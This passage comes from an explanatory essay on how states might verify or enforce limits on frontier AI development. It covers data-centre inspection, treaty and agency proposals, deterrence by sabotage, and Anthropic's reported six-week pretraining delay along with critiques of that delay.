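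Data centres are visible, but inspecting them could still expose secrets. The same cluster may run a chatbot, analyse intelligence and train a military system. Even a record of when its chips are busy could reveal a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Daley expects governments to restrict access for this reason, leaving more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents would then use to demand stricter inspections. He recommends equipment that lets the inspected side confirm exactly what information leaves the building, and joint trials before negotiations begin. It is uncertain whether such equipment would work against a hostile government.

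Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other governments can see an attack more easily than a capability, but only after the damage has happened. Training limits have a similar problem, because finding a banned run gives little protection once someone has copied the finished model. Inspectors would have about three months to find the 100-day run above before it finished.

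### An agency, a treaty or a threat

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Haydn Belfield, whose plan Ansari describes, would pair such an agency with an NPT-style agreement on chips. The pairing matters because inspectors need a rule to enforce, and states have not agreed on one. Critics point out that border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, which chips do not give off, and that the nuclear system took decades to build. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, is more hopeful and thinks preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level nuclear negotiators have managed before, though he expects states to be less willing to accept costly checks on AI.

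The political objections are stronger. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outside access to its models and training processes. Records like those Shavit proposes might eventually address China's objection, but they would not address the American one.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 FLOP, and gather chips into supervised data centres. Inspectors could have a site's power cut off if they could not resolve a doubt about it.

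Governments that expected superintelligence to endanger even its owner would be in something like an assurance game, in which each prefers to comply if the others do. But the plan's limit is so low that small violations would matter. It would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, and 16 of them use about as much power as two electric showers. Coe and Vaynman's point that a limit near zero needs closer inspection than a higher one also applies here.

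The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a similar international slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group accepts that domestic regulation may have to come first. That would let a government start without waiting for its rivals, though it could slow its own AI development only so much before they caught up.

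Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hatz explains that their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that if it tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, they could attack the computers it needed, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. An advantage of this approach is that rivals need not sign a treaty or admit inspectors.

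States that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects would still need to know what their rivals were building. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it were not. About two-thirds of alarms would then be false, and a state that acted on one might start a war over an ordinary project. Nobody has defined how much progress in AI would justify sabotage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The threat of sabotage could also encourage states to hide or protect their data centres, which would make later verification harder.

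### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model files, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

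Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calls Amodei's announcement a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because other companies have not stopped and, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes, it covers pretraining but not all of Anthropic's research. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of reaching those capabilities first, and its other research made up for four-fifths of the lost time, the average delay would be 42 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 2.8 days. These figures are invented, and different assumptions could double or halve the result. The calculation also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Better protection against theft could be worth having even if the capabilities arrive only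 days later.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company waited as long, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions.

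Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause research soon to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. China could partly observe an American pause, since idle data centres use less power. But it would also want to know that the chips were not being used elsewhere, and the United States would want the same assurance before pausing for longer than its lead.
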